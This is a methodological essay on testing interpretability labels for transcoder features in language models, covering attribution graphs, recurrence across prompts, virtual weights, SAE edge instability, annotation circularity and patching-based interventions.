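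On each target prompt, the feature may be in the graph with the predicted role, in the graph with a different role, active but pruned, or inactive. If it was active but pruned, the label was right about when the feature is active, but the feature mattered less than expected on that prompt. If it was inactive, the prediction failed. Recording both cases as "absent" hides whether other features outweighed the feature or its label was wrong. On a near-miss prompt, a feature that is active but pruned still counts against a label that predicted it would be inactive.

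The activity level chosen as the cut-off can change these counts. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt that got Haiku to spell out "BOMB" from the initial letters of other words. On that word, two features related to harmful requests or refusals were active at about 30% and 10% of the highest levels they reached on a plain request for bomb-making instructions. With a 20% cut-off, only the first would count as present.

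Features can be absent for reasons unrelated to a label. Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned rhyme in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may have no feature for some of the words. Researchers should report how many poems lacked these features so that readers can consider both explanations. When testing a single label, they should likewise report how many prompts lacked the feature, especially since no candidate for "say 'during'" was active on all twelve prompts where it should have been.

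### Averages over many graphs

With hundreds of graphs, researchers usually rank features by a score instead of inspecting each appearance. Lindsey and colleagues made graphs for 200 requests from Sorry Bench, a public collection of harmful requests, and sorted the features by their average node influence. Several dozen were consistently influential when Haiku refused, which means that many of them matter for more than one kind of harm.

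The ranking doesn't establish what any of these features means, because a feature that is active whenever the assistant begins a reply could also have a high average. One could check for this by making the same ranking for harmless requests and seeing which features no longer rank high. Lindsey and colleagues describe harmless requests that suit this test because they closely resemble a harmful one. Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed, but it will write one for either product alone.

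An average also can't show that a feature recurs. A feature's influence averages 0.04 whether it is 0.4 on 20 of the 200 prompts and zero on the rest, or 0.04 on all of them.

A power mean can separate the two. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, edit a single fact in the weights of Gemma-2 2B, so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, and compare the attribution graphs before and after. Each feature gets a score for how much its activation and its influence on the answer changed. Their tool can also pool these scores over several phrasings of the same fact. It adds up a feature's scores over all token positions in a prompt and divides by the median for that prompt, so that no prompt dominates because its scores are generally high. It then combines the results s₁, …, s_m from m prompts as

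M = ((s₁^ρ + … + s_m^ρ) / m)^(1/ρ).

Friedman and Song use two values of the exponent ρ. They call the result "breadth" when ρ is 1/2 and "peak" when it is 2.

Suppose two features have scores of (1, 1, 1, 1) and (4, 0, 0, 0) across four phrasings. Both have an ordinary average of 1, and the steady feature also has a power mean of 1 at either exponent. With an exponent of 1/2, the square roots of the other feature's scores (2, 0, 0, 0) average 0.5, which is squared to give 0.25. With an exponent of 2, the squares of its scores (16, 0, 0, 0) average 4, and the square root of that is 2. The steady feature therefore ranks well ahead under breadth (exponent 1/2) but behind under peak (exponent 2). Breadth is the appropriate choice for measuring recurrence, although Friedman and Song released this part of their tool without evaluating it.

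### Filters that remove the failures

Before it pools the scores, the tool discards any feature whose activation rises on some phrasings and falls on others. This removes the cases that would count against a label, though it is reasonable if the aim is a short list of features worth reading. Suppose a feature is labeled "Rome", and after the edit its activation rises on "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" but falls on "To see the Eiffel Tower, tourists travel to". The fall is evidence that the label is wrong or too broad, but the filter removes the feature before anyone sees it. Because the filter keeps only features that move consistently, that consistency can't be cited as support for their labels.

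Some features will pass the filter by chance. If a feature's activation is equally likely to rise or fall on each of four phrasings, it moves the same way on all four with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 1/8. Out of 1,000 such features, about 125 would pass. The true number would probably be higher, because phrasings of the same fact resemble each other, so a feature that rises on one is likely to rise on the next. The rule as written also passes a feature that moves on one phrasing and doesn't change on the other three, and only the power mean penalises it. Anyone who uses such a filter to test labels should publish the number of features it removed and include them in the tally.

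The same work also shows how much a control can change a count. Across 500 edits, the nodes that Friedman and Song classed as newly active made up 94.4% of the edited graph. They then measured how much activations changed on prompts about facts that the edit should not have affected, such as the location of another Paris landmark. When they kept only the nodes whose changes were larger than 99% of these background changes, the figure fell to 14.0%. Without that comparison, almost every feature would have seemed related to the edited fact.

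Friedman and Song also counted how often each feature ranked near the top across 25 different edits. One feature appeared in four, all involving facts about France. It promotes French-looking word fragments and is active in phrases such as "Grand Palais at Paris". Another appeared in twelve edits with no common subject, which showed that it wasn't tied to a particular topic. The text that activates it has no clear theme either, so it has no usable label. It appears at the token and in the layers where the editing method makes its changes, so they suspect that it responds to the editing itself and advise readers to discount it.

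### More often than a random feature

Palit and colleagues instead compare recurrence with chance. They start from a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity from a model's activations, and build attribution graphs that explain the probe's score instead of the next token. A feature's role in these graphs is therefore to help make the concept detectable, and it need not affect what the model writes. Across 100 prompts for each of four concepts (toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness), they found that the features most useful for predicting the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times more often than a random feature. They conclude that graphs for the same concept share a core set of features but otherwise vary widely.

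The comparison with a random feature is weak evidence because most features in a large dictionary are inactive on most prompts. If a random feature appeared in 1% of graphs, one that appeared ten times as often would still be missing from 90%. Some of the best predictors of the truthfulness score were present for only 14 to 21 of the 100 prompts. They may be important when they are active, but they can hardly belong to a core that most of the graphs share.

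The way they chose the features also guarantees some of the excess. They used a regression to predict the probe's score from which features were present. A feature present on only one or two prompts helps little with that prediction, so the selected features were bound to be more common than average. Selecting features on half of the prompts and counting them on the other half would remove part of this advantage. Comparing them with features that are about as active in general would be a fairer test.

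The ratio also doesn't measure how much two graphs for the same concept overlap. Palit and colleagues report overlap only for other comparisons. For a single prompt, graphs built at neighbouring layers have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.9 from the early middle layers on. Graphs for truthfulness and for reasoning overlap by less than 0.07 on average, even at the layers where they are most alike. This second figure is a useful control because it suggests that the features in these graphs aren't just the ones that appear in every graph, although it doesn't test what any one of them means.

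### Short probe prompts

Making a graph takes much more compute than checking a feature's activation. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, make one graph and have a language model write four or five short "probe prompts" (unrelated to linear probes) about the concepts in it. They then measure each feature's activation on every token of these prompts and label the feature by fixed rules. A feature that consistently peaks on one content word, such as "Texas", gets that word as its label. A feature from layer 7 or later that peaks on words like "is" and "the" gets a "say X" label, where X is usually the nearest content word that follows. Features with the same type and label form a supernode.

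One feature from the Dallas graph is labeled "Say (capital)". It activates at 3.6 on the final "is" of the Dallas question, 26.3 on the "is" in "The capital city of Texas is Austin", and about 63 on the "the" just before "capital city" in a longer sentence. It is inactive in "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas" and "A state in the United States is Texas". These two sentences are near misses, since a feature that only predicted a place name should have been active in both.

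The feature might also mean "say the word 'capital'" and have little to do with naming a city, since it is most active where the next word is "capital". The value of 26.3 before "Austin" counts against this, but the value on the Dallas question is only about 6% of the maximum. With a cut-off at 10%, the feature would count as inactive on the prompt whose graph it came from. A prompt such as "the startup raised ten million dollars in venture" would help test this reading, because the next word is "capital" and no city is involved.

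Birardi and Paulo describe their probe prompts as positive variations on the original. They expect near-miss prompts to discriminate much better but leave them to future work. They also exclude features whose type or label is stable on less than 60% of the probe prompts. Like the filter in Circuit-Diff, this rule would remove some of the evidence against a label. Friedman and Song, who adapted the method, report that the released code behind the published tables omits the rule.

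The rules for counting can also fail. On a French version of the question about the opposite of "small", the pipeline gave incoherent results because its list of function words was in English. Grouping became reliable again once Birardi and Paulo added French function words. When a feature seems to disappear in another language, it is worth checking the measurement before concluding that the label is wrong.

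An early version of probe prompting relied on graph scores and on consistency across prompts, which are correlational evidence. The June 2026 version adds 44,596 interventions on Gemma-2 2B. In a typical one, Birardi and Paulo suppress the feature groups labelled for one state, its capital and a city in it, amplify the corresponding groups for another state, and check whether the model now names the other state's capital. This worked for 72.8% of the pairs of US states. It worked for 0.7% when they used random features from outside the labelled groups, matched in number and layer. It worked for 4.2% when they used the most influential features in the graph, whatever their labels. For painters, the labelled groups succeeded in only 18.9% of cases, compared with 1.1% for random features and 7.1% for influential ones.

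The success rates for the labelled groups are lenient, because a pair counts as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked after a search for the right strength. With all three groups at the default strength, the rate for US states was 31.5%, still far above the controls. But the interventions test whole groups, and a group of forty features can have the expected effect even if several are mislabelled. The interventions therefore support the label of a group much more than the label of any one feature in it.

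The random controls also prevented a misleading result. In three of the four domains, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, so a test of suppression alone would have ranked the random features higher. The labelled groups stood out because they moved the model to a specific new answer.

### Twenty prompts from five templates

Suppose someone has followed this advice for "say a capital" and written five templates, each with four target prompts and four near misses. The invented results below give the number of graphs in which the feature has the predicted role.

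| Template | Target prompts | Near-miss prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia sentence | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Quiz question | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Travel diary | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| French sentence | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Row in a table | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Total | 16 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The feature appears on every target prompt in four of the templates and on none in the fifth, the table format, so the overall rate of 80% doesn't describe any single template. If the four misses were spread at random over the twenty target prompts, the chance of all four landing in one template would be 5 in 4,845, or about one in a thousand. The misses are therefore almost certainly due to the table format. The next step is to check whether the feature was inactive on those prompts or active but pruned. The three appearances on near-miss prompts should also be checked, since they might all involve states like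 Arizona, whose largest city is its capital.

The totals also exaggerate the amount of evidence. If all forty prompts were independent and the feature had no preference for target prompts, at least 16 of its 19 appearances would fall on them about once in 23,000 tries. But the four prompts in a template differ only in the name of a place, so once the feature has appeared on the first quiz question, we should expect it on the other three. If we treat each template as a single test, four templates favour the targets and one shows no difference. When a feature with no preference shows a difference in four templates, all four will favour the targets one time in 16, so this result is mild evidence, as expected from so few tests.

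There is a standard correction for samples that come in groups. With n prompts in groups of k, the number of independent prompts that would give the same precision is about

n / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where r is the correlation between results in the same group. If r is 0, the twenty target prompts are worth twenty. If r is 0.5, they are worth 20/2.5, or 8. In the invented results each template is all or nothing, so r is 1 and they are worth 5.

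The state-capital interventions have the same problem on a larger scale. The 2,450 pairs come from only 50 states, each of which is the target in 49 pairs. Birardi and Paulo found that some states, including Nevada, Maine and Vermont, hardly ever worked as targets. They suggest that the model was already unlikely to name those capitals. If so, the 49 results with Vermont as the target are closer to one result than to 49 independent ones, and the 72.8% figure is less precise than it would be with 2,450 independent pairs.

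With a fixed number of graphs, writing more templates is better than filling in more cities. If r is 0.5, twenty prompts from ten templates give as much information as about 13 independent prompts, compared with 8 if they come from five templates. Using two prompts per template gives somewhat less precision than using twenty separate templates, but estimating r requires at least two.

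## Which parts of a recurring role are guaranteed in advance

Suppose that two transcoder features, "capital city" and the later "say a capital", are both active on the last token of sixteen prompts, and that all sixteen graphs have a positive direct edge from the first to the second. Training fixed the sign of this edge before anyone wrote the prompts. The sixteen positive edges are therefore not sixteen confirmations of a role, because none of the graphs could have had a negative edge.

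### Why a direct edge keeps its sign

Each transcoder feature has two vectors. The encoder vector e determines how active the feature is, and the decoder vector d is what the feature adds to the residual stream, in proportion to its activation. Before the threshold, the input to a target feature t is

e_t · x + b_t,

where x is the residual stream at that token, b_t is a constant, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Since x is the sum of everything that earlier layers have added, we can pick out the part that comes from a source feature s. If its activation is a_s, that part is a_s d_s, so the source contributes

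a_s × (d_s · e_t) = a_s × V.

V is the virtual weight. It depends only on trained vectors, so it is the same for every prompt. (In a cross-layer transcoder, d_s is the sum of the vectors that the source writes to its own layer and to the others before the target's.)

An activation can't be negative, so the contribution always has the same sign as V. For example, if d_s is (3, −2) and e_t is (1, 0.5), then V is 3 − 1 = 2. Activations of 4, 0.5 and 7 on three prompts give contributions of 8, 1 and 14. The model also rescales the residual stream before each layer, by a factor that depends on the prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues explain that one can treat this as multiplying by a constant measured on that prompt. The constant is positive, so it changes the size of the contribution but not its sign.

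When both features are active, a positive V makes the direct contribution positive whatever the features mean, so the sign can't favour one label over another. The sixteen graphs do show that the two features were active together sixteen times, which wasn't guaranteed. But running the model on the prompts would show this without any graphs.

The virtual weight can still be evidence, but it counts only once. Dunefsky and colleagues used fixed weights this way to study how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. They took the layer-10 features whose activation varied most across a hundred such prompts, then used the weights alone to find which first-layer features connect to them most strongly through one attention head. The top connections included features for two-digit numbers. Only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit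 numbers, so this result could easily have failed to appear. The weight calculation doesn't use a prompt, so repeating it for another prompt would have added no evidence.

Most virtual weights are less helpful. Millions of features read from and write to the same residual stream, so nearly every pair has some weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. They listed the strongest connections of a "say a game name" feature in their 18-layer model and found that many led to features with no clear relation to games. In a larger check, they measured the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest one-in-a-million positive weights, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together in that sample. A large weight therefore doesn't show that the model uses the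 connection. (Rescaling the weights by how strongly features are active together, as TWERA does, removes much of the interference.)

Edges at the two ends of a graph are also partly fixed. The direct effect of a token on a feature at the same position depends on the token's embedding, the vector that represents it when it enters the model. Dunefsky and colleagues computed this effect for every token in the vocabulary. For one first-layer feature in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests a label like "Eastern European surnames". The graph for any prompt containing "kowski" will show that token feeding the feature if the feature is active.

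A feature's direct effect on each possible next token is a fixed weight times its activation. If someone labels a feature "say Austin" because its weights promote "Austin", a positive direct contribution to "Austin" in the next graph follows from those same weights, so it adds no new evidence for the label.

### What can still vary

The sign is guaranteed only for the part of an edge that stays in the residual stream at one token. Attention heads can carry the source's output too, both to later tokens and back to the same one. Each such route has a fixed strength u, which one can compute from the trained weights, but the model multiplies it by an attention weight α between 0 and 1 that depends on the prompt. Leaving normalisation aside, the whole edge between two features at the same token is

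A = a_s × (V + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + …).

Suppose V is 2 and one attention route has a strength of −5. If α is 0.1, the bracket is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If α is 0.6, the bracket is 2 − 3 = −1, and the edge is negative. So an edge that keeps its sign across varied prompts provides some information if attention contributes a large share of it. Published graphs usually show only the total, so one has to calculate a_s × V separately to see how much of the edge was guaranteed.

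An edge between features on different tokens has no V term, only the attention routes. One example is the edge in a Dallas graph from "Texas" on the token "Dallas" to "say Austin" on the last token. This edge can shrink to almost nothing if the model stops attending to "Dallas", and it can change sign if two routes have opposite effects. If the edge keeps appearing when the wording and the distance between the tokens change, the model regularly moves that information to where it is used.

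However, the graph doesn't show why the information moved, which can lead to a wrong label. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, where the right option was "(B) 1945". In the graph, the answer "B" came from a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". The graph left out how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that step happens when the model computes where to attend.

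Now imagine fifty graphs of questions whose correct answer is B. They might all show this feature feeding the answer, and an annotator might label it "correct answer". But if it responds to any text after "(b)", it will also be active when the correct answer is C. In that case the model would presumably attend elsewhere, the edge would be weak, and pruning might remove the feature from the graph. Only a record of its activation would reveal the mistake. (Ameisen and colleagues did find three other features that seem to be active on correct options, and interventions showed that these play a crucial role.)

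A feature's influence through several steps isn't guaranteed either. Suppose a source activates two intermediate features, one of which promotes "Austin" while the other suppresses it. Both edges from the source are positive on every prompt, but its total effect on "Austin" depends on which intermediate feature is active and how strongly each affects the answer. This is how the features for 4+5 can promote 9 and still contribute to the answer 27. Recurrence of these multi-step effects can provide new evidence about what a feature means, as long as one follows the signed paths and not just node influence.

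Longer paths also depend more on whether the graph describes the original model correctly. Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured how much later features changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence predicted from the graph. The replacement model matched the original reasonably well one layer after a change, but much less well over many layers. A multi-step role that recurs in graphs may therefore be a property of the replacement model rather than the original.

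A particular downstream feature isn't guaranteed to be active. A contribution of 8 from one source won't activate a target whose other inputs add up to −10. Graphs normally include only active features, so they don't show these failures. If "say a capital" is active on twenty prompts and its usual target is active on twelve of them, the graphs will show twelve edges with the same sign and no exceptions, although the correct count is twelve out of twenty.

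Leaving out inactive features also hides suppression. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress the "can't answer" features. When the suppression is complete, the "can't answer" features are inactive, so the graph omits them and the negative edges to them. Counting edges will therefore tend to underestimate how regularly one feature inhibits another. Ameisen and colleagues recovered the missing features by including any that were active for either Michael Jordan or Michael Batkin.

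### Edges between SAE features

Sparse autoencoders don't provide the same guarantee. An SAE describes the activations before and after an MLP layer but leaves the layer itself in place, so an edge from an earlier feature to a later one has to pass through the layer's neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues write the usual estimate of this edge as

z × (∂z′/∂y) × (∂y/∂z),

where z is the activation of the earlier feature, z′ that of the later one, and y the output of the MLP. The last factor measures how the MLP's output responds to a small change in the earlier feature. It depends on which neurons are active, and therefore on everything else in the prompt.

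A layer with two neurons is enough to reverse the sign of the edge between the same two features, even with all the weights unchanged. Suppose that on two prompts, the source feature has an activation of 1 and adds 1 to the input of each neuron. The target feature adds the first neuron's output and subtracts twice the second's, and other inputs keep the target active on both prompts. On one prompt, other features hold the second neuron below its threshold, so only the first responds to the source, and the edge is +1. On the other prompt, both neurons are active, and the edge is 1 − 2 = −1.

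Dunefsky and colleagues say that SAE circuits lack input-invariance. Measuring an SAE edge on a single prompt reveals little about its effect on other prompts, while averaging over many prompts hides how much it mattered on any one of them. A transcoder separates the part of an edge that is the same for every prompt, the virtual weight, from the part that depends on the prompt, the activation.

The invariance is a property of the transcoder, and the original MLP may not share it. One GPT-2 feature is active on "caught" when it is a participle. Its activation in the original model was 19.97 for "He was caught" and 0.81 for "He caught the ball". When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced all the earlier MLP layers with transcoders, the values were 16.45 and 9.00. The transcoders had lost most of the model's distinction between the two uses, so a graph built from them would represent it poorly. Some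 of the regularity in transcoder graphs could come from using transcoders with fixed connections in place of MLP layers whose responses vary.

An SAE edge that keeps its sign over many varied prompts is more informative than a direct transcoder edge that does the same, because the SAE edge could have reversed each time the other words changed which neurons were active. One exception is the edge from an MLP's output to the residual stream just after it. That step involves only addition, so the connection is as fixed as one between transcoder features. Prompts from a single template may also leave nearly the same neurons active, and a stable edge is then to be expected.

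The best-known SAE graphs can't be used to check this directly, because they combine many prompts. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied Pythia-70M, a very small open model, with SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer. They used pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". To measure a feature's effect, one runs the model on the first prompt, sets the feature to the value it has on the second, and records the change in

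m = log P("are") − log P("is").

Doing this separately for every feature would take too long, so they estimated the effect by multiplying the gradient of m with respect to the feature by the difference between the feature's two values. This straight-line estimate was too low in the earliest layers. They therefore used gradients from ten points between the two values, which is more accurate but takes more computation. For tasks without natural pairs, they estimated the effect of setting the feature to zero.

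They estimated edges in a similar way, averaged them over the prompts, and kept those whose average exceeded a threshold in absolute value. When the prompts followed a template, they averaged each token position separately. Otherwise they summed the effects over all positions in each prompt before averaging.

An average doesn't show how consistent an edge is across prompts. Effects of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 on four prompts have the same mean as 3, −2, 3 and −2, so the finished graph would show the same positive edge for both. Effects of 1, −1, 1 and −1 average zero, so the edge would disappear even though it has an effect on every prompt. Anyone using the stability of SAE edges as evidence needs the value for each prompt, or at least the share of prompts on which the sign agrees with the average.

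Averaging can also merge different mechanisms. Marks and colleagues automatically sorted passages of text into thousands of clusters and computed a circuit for each. In one cluster, where the next word was "to", the circuit contained two mechanisms, although the passages had at first seemed to involve only one. One feature promotes "to" after words that can take an infinitive, and another is active on the objects of verbs or prepositions and promotes "to" after them. Another cluster, about continuing sequences, combined general features for "the next item" with narrow ones that recognise a repeated pattern such as "A3 … A" and retrieve the 3. In an averaged graph, all these features look like parts of one recurring circuit, even if few prompts use them all.

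### Labels written from the graph

The way a label was written can also guarantee recurrence. Suppose an annotator can't interpret a middle-layer feature from its activating passages. They see that "capital" feeds it and that it feeds "say Austin", so they label it "say a capital". In the next graph, "capital" feeds it again. The label fits because the annotator chose it to fit that neighbour. If the edge is direct and at the same token, its sign was also fixed in advance, so the second graph is almost no test of the label.

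The neighbours' labels may not be independent either. If the annotator named the "capital" feature partly because it fed a feature that looked like "say a capital", each label would depend on the other. The path could then make sense in every graph even if both labels were wrong.

Human annotators still have good reason to use the graph. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatically generated labels but generally found human ones more reliable. The objection to labels also applies to their supernodes, however. They sometimes grouped features based on similar inputs and outputs in the graph, and generally wanted the members of a group to affect later nodes with the same sign. A supernode built this way will have consistent edges on the prompt used to build it, so its consistency is evidence only on new prompts, with its membership held fixed.

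The pipeline in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* avoids much of this circularity because it ignores the edges. Patel and colleagues have GPT-5 mini describe each feature and then sort the descriptions into supernodes in three stages. It forms groups from the 50 most influential features, assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, then merges or drops groups and moves misplaced features. While sorting, it isn't given the features' layers, positions or edges. If a "capital" group turns out to feed a "say a capital" group, the pipeline didn't use that edge to choose the names.

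Patel and colleagues compared the groups with human ones using 15 graphs that Hanna and colleagues had annotated by hand. A language model wrote a description of each group, and another test measured whether a model could use it to pick out which one of ten feature descriptions, or which five of ten passages, belonged to the group.

| Groups | Correct feature | Correct passages |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 66.6% | 81.8% |
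| Pipeline, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Pipeline, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The pipeline's lead in the first column is partly built in, because the pipeline groups features with similar descriptions and the test is whether a group's description resembles that of one of its members. Human annotators sometimes group features by their role on the prompt, as with the "synergy" feature in the Michael Jordan supernode, and this lowers their score. Humans and the pipeline score about the same on passages, which are closer to the original evidence. Neither score measures whether a group has the right inputs or the right effect on the output.

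Ignoring the edges doesn't remove every circularity. The descriptions use promoted tokens, so direct edges to those tokens still can't test a "say X" label. The grouping stage also receives the prompt and the model's three most likely next tokens. From a question about Dallas, a language model can infer that Texas is the missing step, which may bias it toward forming a "Texas" group. Some of the pipeline's 97 successes on the 100 capital-city questions may reflect this bias. In one of the three exceptions, the pruned graph had no features for the intermediate place and the pipeline correctly formed no group for it, which is reassuring but is only one case. A stronger check would be to remove the relevant features from many graphs and count how often the pipeline still reports the group.

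Patel and colleagues also tested the groups by intervention. Setting the intermediate-place features to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it. Since the pipeline had formed the groups without interventions, this was a separate source of evidence.

Leaving out graph context can also make labels too coarse. On arithmetic prompts, the pipeline's labels did not show the known structure of the calculation. Patel and colleagues tested only one annotating model and one set of transcoders, on fairly simple tasks, and they suggest adding positions and edges to improve the labels. That may well help, but agreement between the labels and the edges would then be a weaker test.

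### Labelling from one source and testing on another

The remedy is to label a feature using one kind of evidence and test the label against another. Dunefsky and colleagues did this in nine blind case studies of GPT-2 features. They worked out what each feature responds to from its weights and circuits, and only then read the text that activated it. They chose this order because a researcher who has already seen the text tends to look for circuits that confirm what it suggests.

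In one study, researchers traced a feature's inputs on a prompt they knew only by number. The current token activated features for semicolons, and earlier tokens activated features for years, surnames and opening brackets. The researchers guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in academic citations, and the first passage they had traced turned out to contain "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". Many of the passages that activated the feature most had a comma before the year, but the circuits included no comma feature. The feature's activation was 12.5 on "(Leisman, 1976;" and 12.1 on "(Leisman 1976;", so the comma had little effect, as its absence from the circuits had suggested.

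Five of the nine guesses were correct, two were mostly correct and two failed. One of the five correct guesses was that a feature was largely uninterpretable. Nine features are too few to estimate a general success rate. The guess for the "caught" feature was too broad. Strong connections from features for "captured" and "catch" suggested that it responds to past-tense synonyms of "to catch", but its top passages contained only forms of "caught". The weights had shown what could activate the feature, not only what usually does.

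In one of the failures, recurrence was misleading. On three prompts, the researchers traced a feature's inputs back through different intermediate features and each time reached the same first-layer feature, for the word "estimated". They concluded that the feature they were tracing responds to phrases like "with a total estimated", and the repeated connection made this wrong label more convincing. All three prompts had come from the handful, out of 12,800, that activated the feature most strongly. When the researchers read passages at a range of activation levels, some of the strongest matched the label but many of the weaker ones were quite different, so they reclassified it as a feature of the local context.

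What counts as a separate test depends on how the annotator chose the label.

| Source of the label | What new graphs will repeat | What could still prove the label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that activate the feature | Activity on similar text | Its neighbours in graphs, activity on near-miss prompts, the effect of changing it |
| Tokens that it promotes | Direct contributions to those tokens | The text that activates it, its effect through other features |
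| Its neighbours in a graph | Direct contributions to and from the same features at the same token | Activity on text chosen without the graph, the effect of changing it on the output |

The last row specifies the output because, with attention frozen, an intervention will confirm a direct effect on a neighbour almost automatically.

Annotators who need all three sources to write a usable label can instead split the prompts in half, write the label and its predictions from the graphs of one half, and only then look at the graphs of the other. This protects against fitting the label to particular graphs, but the fixed parts of an edge are the same for every prompt, so they still count as evidence only once, however many prompts are in the second half.

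## Intervening on the feature in other prompts

Only an intervention can show whether a feature contributes to the answer. The inhibition experiments on the Dallas graph used the Dallas prompt, so they support an explanation of that one prompt. A label such as "say a capital" is a claim about many prompts, so testing it requires intervening on prompts that weren't used to choose the label.

Such experiments are easy to run. The circuit-tracer library can set a feature to any value on any text, and Hanna and colleagues note that this doesn't require a graph of that text. They list transcoders for the library that cover open models of up to 27 billion parameters.

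### From a label to a measurement

Suppose the label is "say a capital" and the new prompt is "People in El Paso elect a state legislature that meets in". The obvious prediction is that removing the feature will make "Austin" less likely. But almost any damage to a model makes the right answer less likely. A better prediction is that "Austin" will lose ground to Texas cities that aren't capitals, which one can measure with

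m = log P("Austin") − log P("Houston").

Suppose (with invented numbers) that the model gives "Austin" a probability of 0.60 and "Houston" 0.03, a ratio of 20 to 1. If removing the feature changes these to 0.30 and 0.06, the ratio falls to 5 to 1, and m falls by the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4. If removing it instead changes them to 0.30 and 0.015, the probability of "Austin" falls just as much but m stays the same, so the result doesn't suggest that the feature favours capitals. Removing a "Texas" feature should also leave m roughly unchanged, because it should make both cities less likely and the capitals of other states more likely.

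It also helps to predict what an intervention should leave unchanged. In the graph for Michael Jordan's sport, two paths lead to the answer "basketball", one from his name and one from the word "sport". Ameisen and colleagues found that inhibiting the features on either path strongly affected the answer but had comparatively little effect on the features on the other path, as expected if the paths are parallel.

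Some labels don't imply a particular next word. In their review of circuit research, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe features in a small Llama model that track where clauses end. These features matter for fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" can be the object of "changed" or the subject of what comes next. Changing the features changes how the model continues. Scoring such a test requires sampling many continuations and counting how many take each reading.

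The test prompts should exclude the passages used to write the label and every prompt whose graph the annotator has read. Some should come from the same family as the original prompt and others from different families, with the two groups scored separately. If the feature is inactive on a prompt where it should be active according to the label, the label has failed, but in a different way than if the feature were active and had no effect.

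Most interventions multiply the feature's activation by some factor, which changes nothing if the activation is zero. If a "6 and 9" feature is inactive on a near-miss prompt such as 27+48, the prediction that removing it will leave the answer unchanged is therefore bound to succeed. That success adds no evidence beyond the earlier check that the feature was inactive. Injecting the feature does test the label, as long as the right answer doesn't already end in 5. On 26+48, for example, the label predicts that the last digit of the answer will change from 4 to 5.

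The last requirement is to compare the labelled feature with control features, because any large enough change to the residual stream will disturb the output. In experiments by Birardi and Paulo, random features sometimes suppressed an answer more than the labelled ones did. The controls should be active on the same token, in the same layer and at a similar level, and should have decoder vectors of similar length, so that changing them moves the residual stream about as far. If the labelled feature is no different from twenty such controls, it will still have the largest effect of the 21 about 5% of the time.

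### Constrained and iterative patching

A cross-layer transcoder feature writes to many layers, which makes it awkward to change. Adding the change at each layer as the model runs is the simplest method, but it counts part of the effect twice. A change at layer 2 already alters what the model computes at layer 3, so also adding the feature's own contribution to layer 3 may repeat the same change.

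Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers and calculate what each MLP layer in the range would output if the feature had its new activation and everything else stayed the same. They then fix the MLP outputs in the range at those values, so that no MLP layer there can respond to the intervention, and let the model compute normally after the range. They also keep the attention patterns from the original run.

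This makes some of the results automatic. If one multiplies the source's activation by M, and the range extends to the target's layer, the input to the target changes by

(M − 1) × A(s→t),

where A(s→t) is the edge in the graph (leaving aside any change in normalisation). In the invented Dallas example, "Texas" supplied 6 of the total input of 8 to "say Austin". Setting M to 0 reduces the total to 2. Setting it to −1 reduces it to −4, so "say Austin" becomes inactive. Both results follow from the edge by arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues say that such direct effects are "nearly forced to be confirmed" in these experiments. The same reasoning applies to a new prompt, so twenty prompts on which inhibiting one feature weakens its direct neighbour are not twenty successes.

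The evidence comes from the intervention's later effects. Suppose we inhibit "capital", which feeds "say a capital", which feeds "say Austin", and end the intervention's range of layers where "say a capital" reads its input. "Say a capital" is then certain to drop, but how "say Austin" and the output respond depends on the later layers of the original model. Lindsey and colleagues note that the graph's predictions can fail there because mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm a direct effect, or because a path of several steps may exist only in the replacement model. They treat the model's output as the most important evidence, since it is simple to interpret and these artefacts don't affect it.

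Iterative patching lets the features inside the range respond to the intervention. After each change, the transcoder recomputes the features that read from the altered layers, and at the end of the range the experimenter puts the resulting residual stream back into the model. This includes knock-on effects that constrained patching blocks. But the transcoder computes those effects inside the range, so checking them against the graph partly compares the replacement model with itself. Errors also build up with repeated encoding and decoding.

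The published experiments on Haiku used constrained patching, while circuit-tracer uses iterative patching by default. Repeating a Haiku experiment on an open model with the default settings is therefore a different test, and a different result may come from the patching method.

Freezing attention can also make a correct label appear wrong. When Haiku gives the opposite of "small", the antonym features seem to affect the "say large" features largely by changing where attention heads attend. Holding attention fixed would block that route and could make the antonym features look unimportant. If a feature has little effect with attention frozen, the intervention is worth repeating with attention free to change before rejecting the label.

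### How the settings can produce a success

An experimenter has to choose which layers to intervene on, how strong to make the change, and which features to change together. There are legitimate reasons for each choice, but each can also make a weak label look strong. Ameisen and colleagues' study of an acronym in their 18-layer model involved all three choices.

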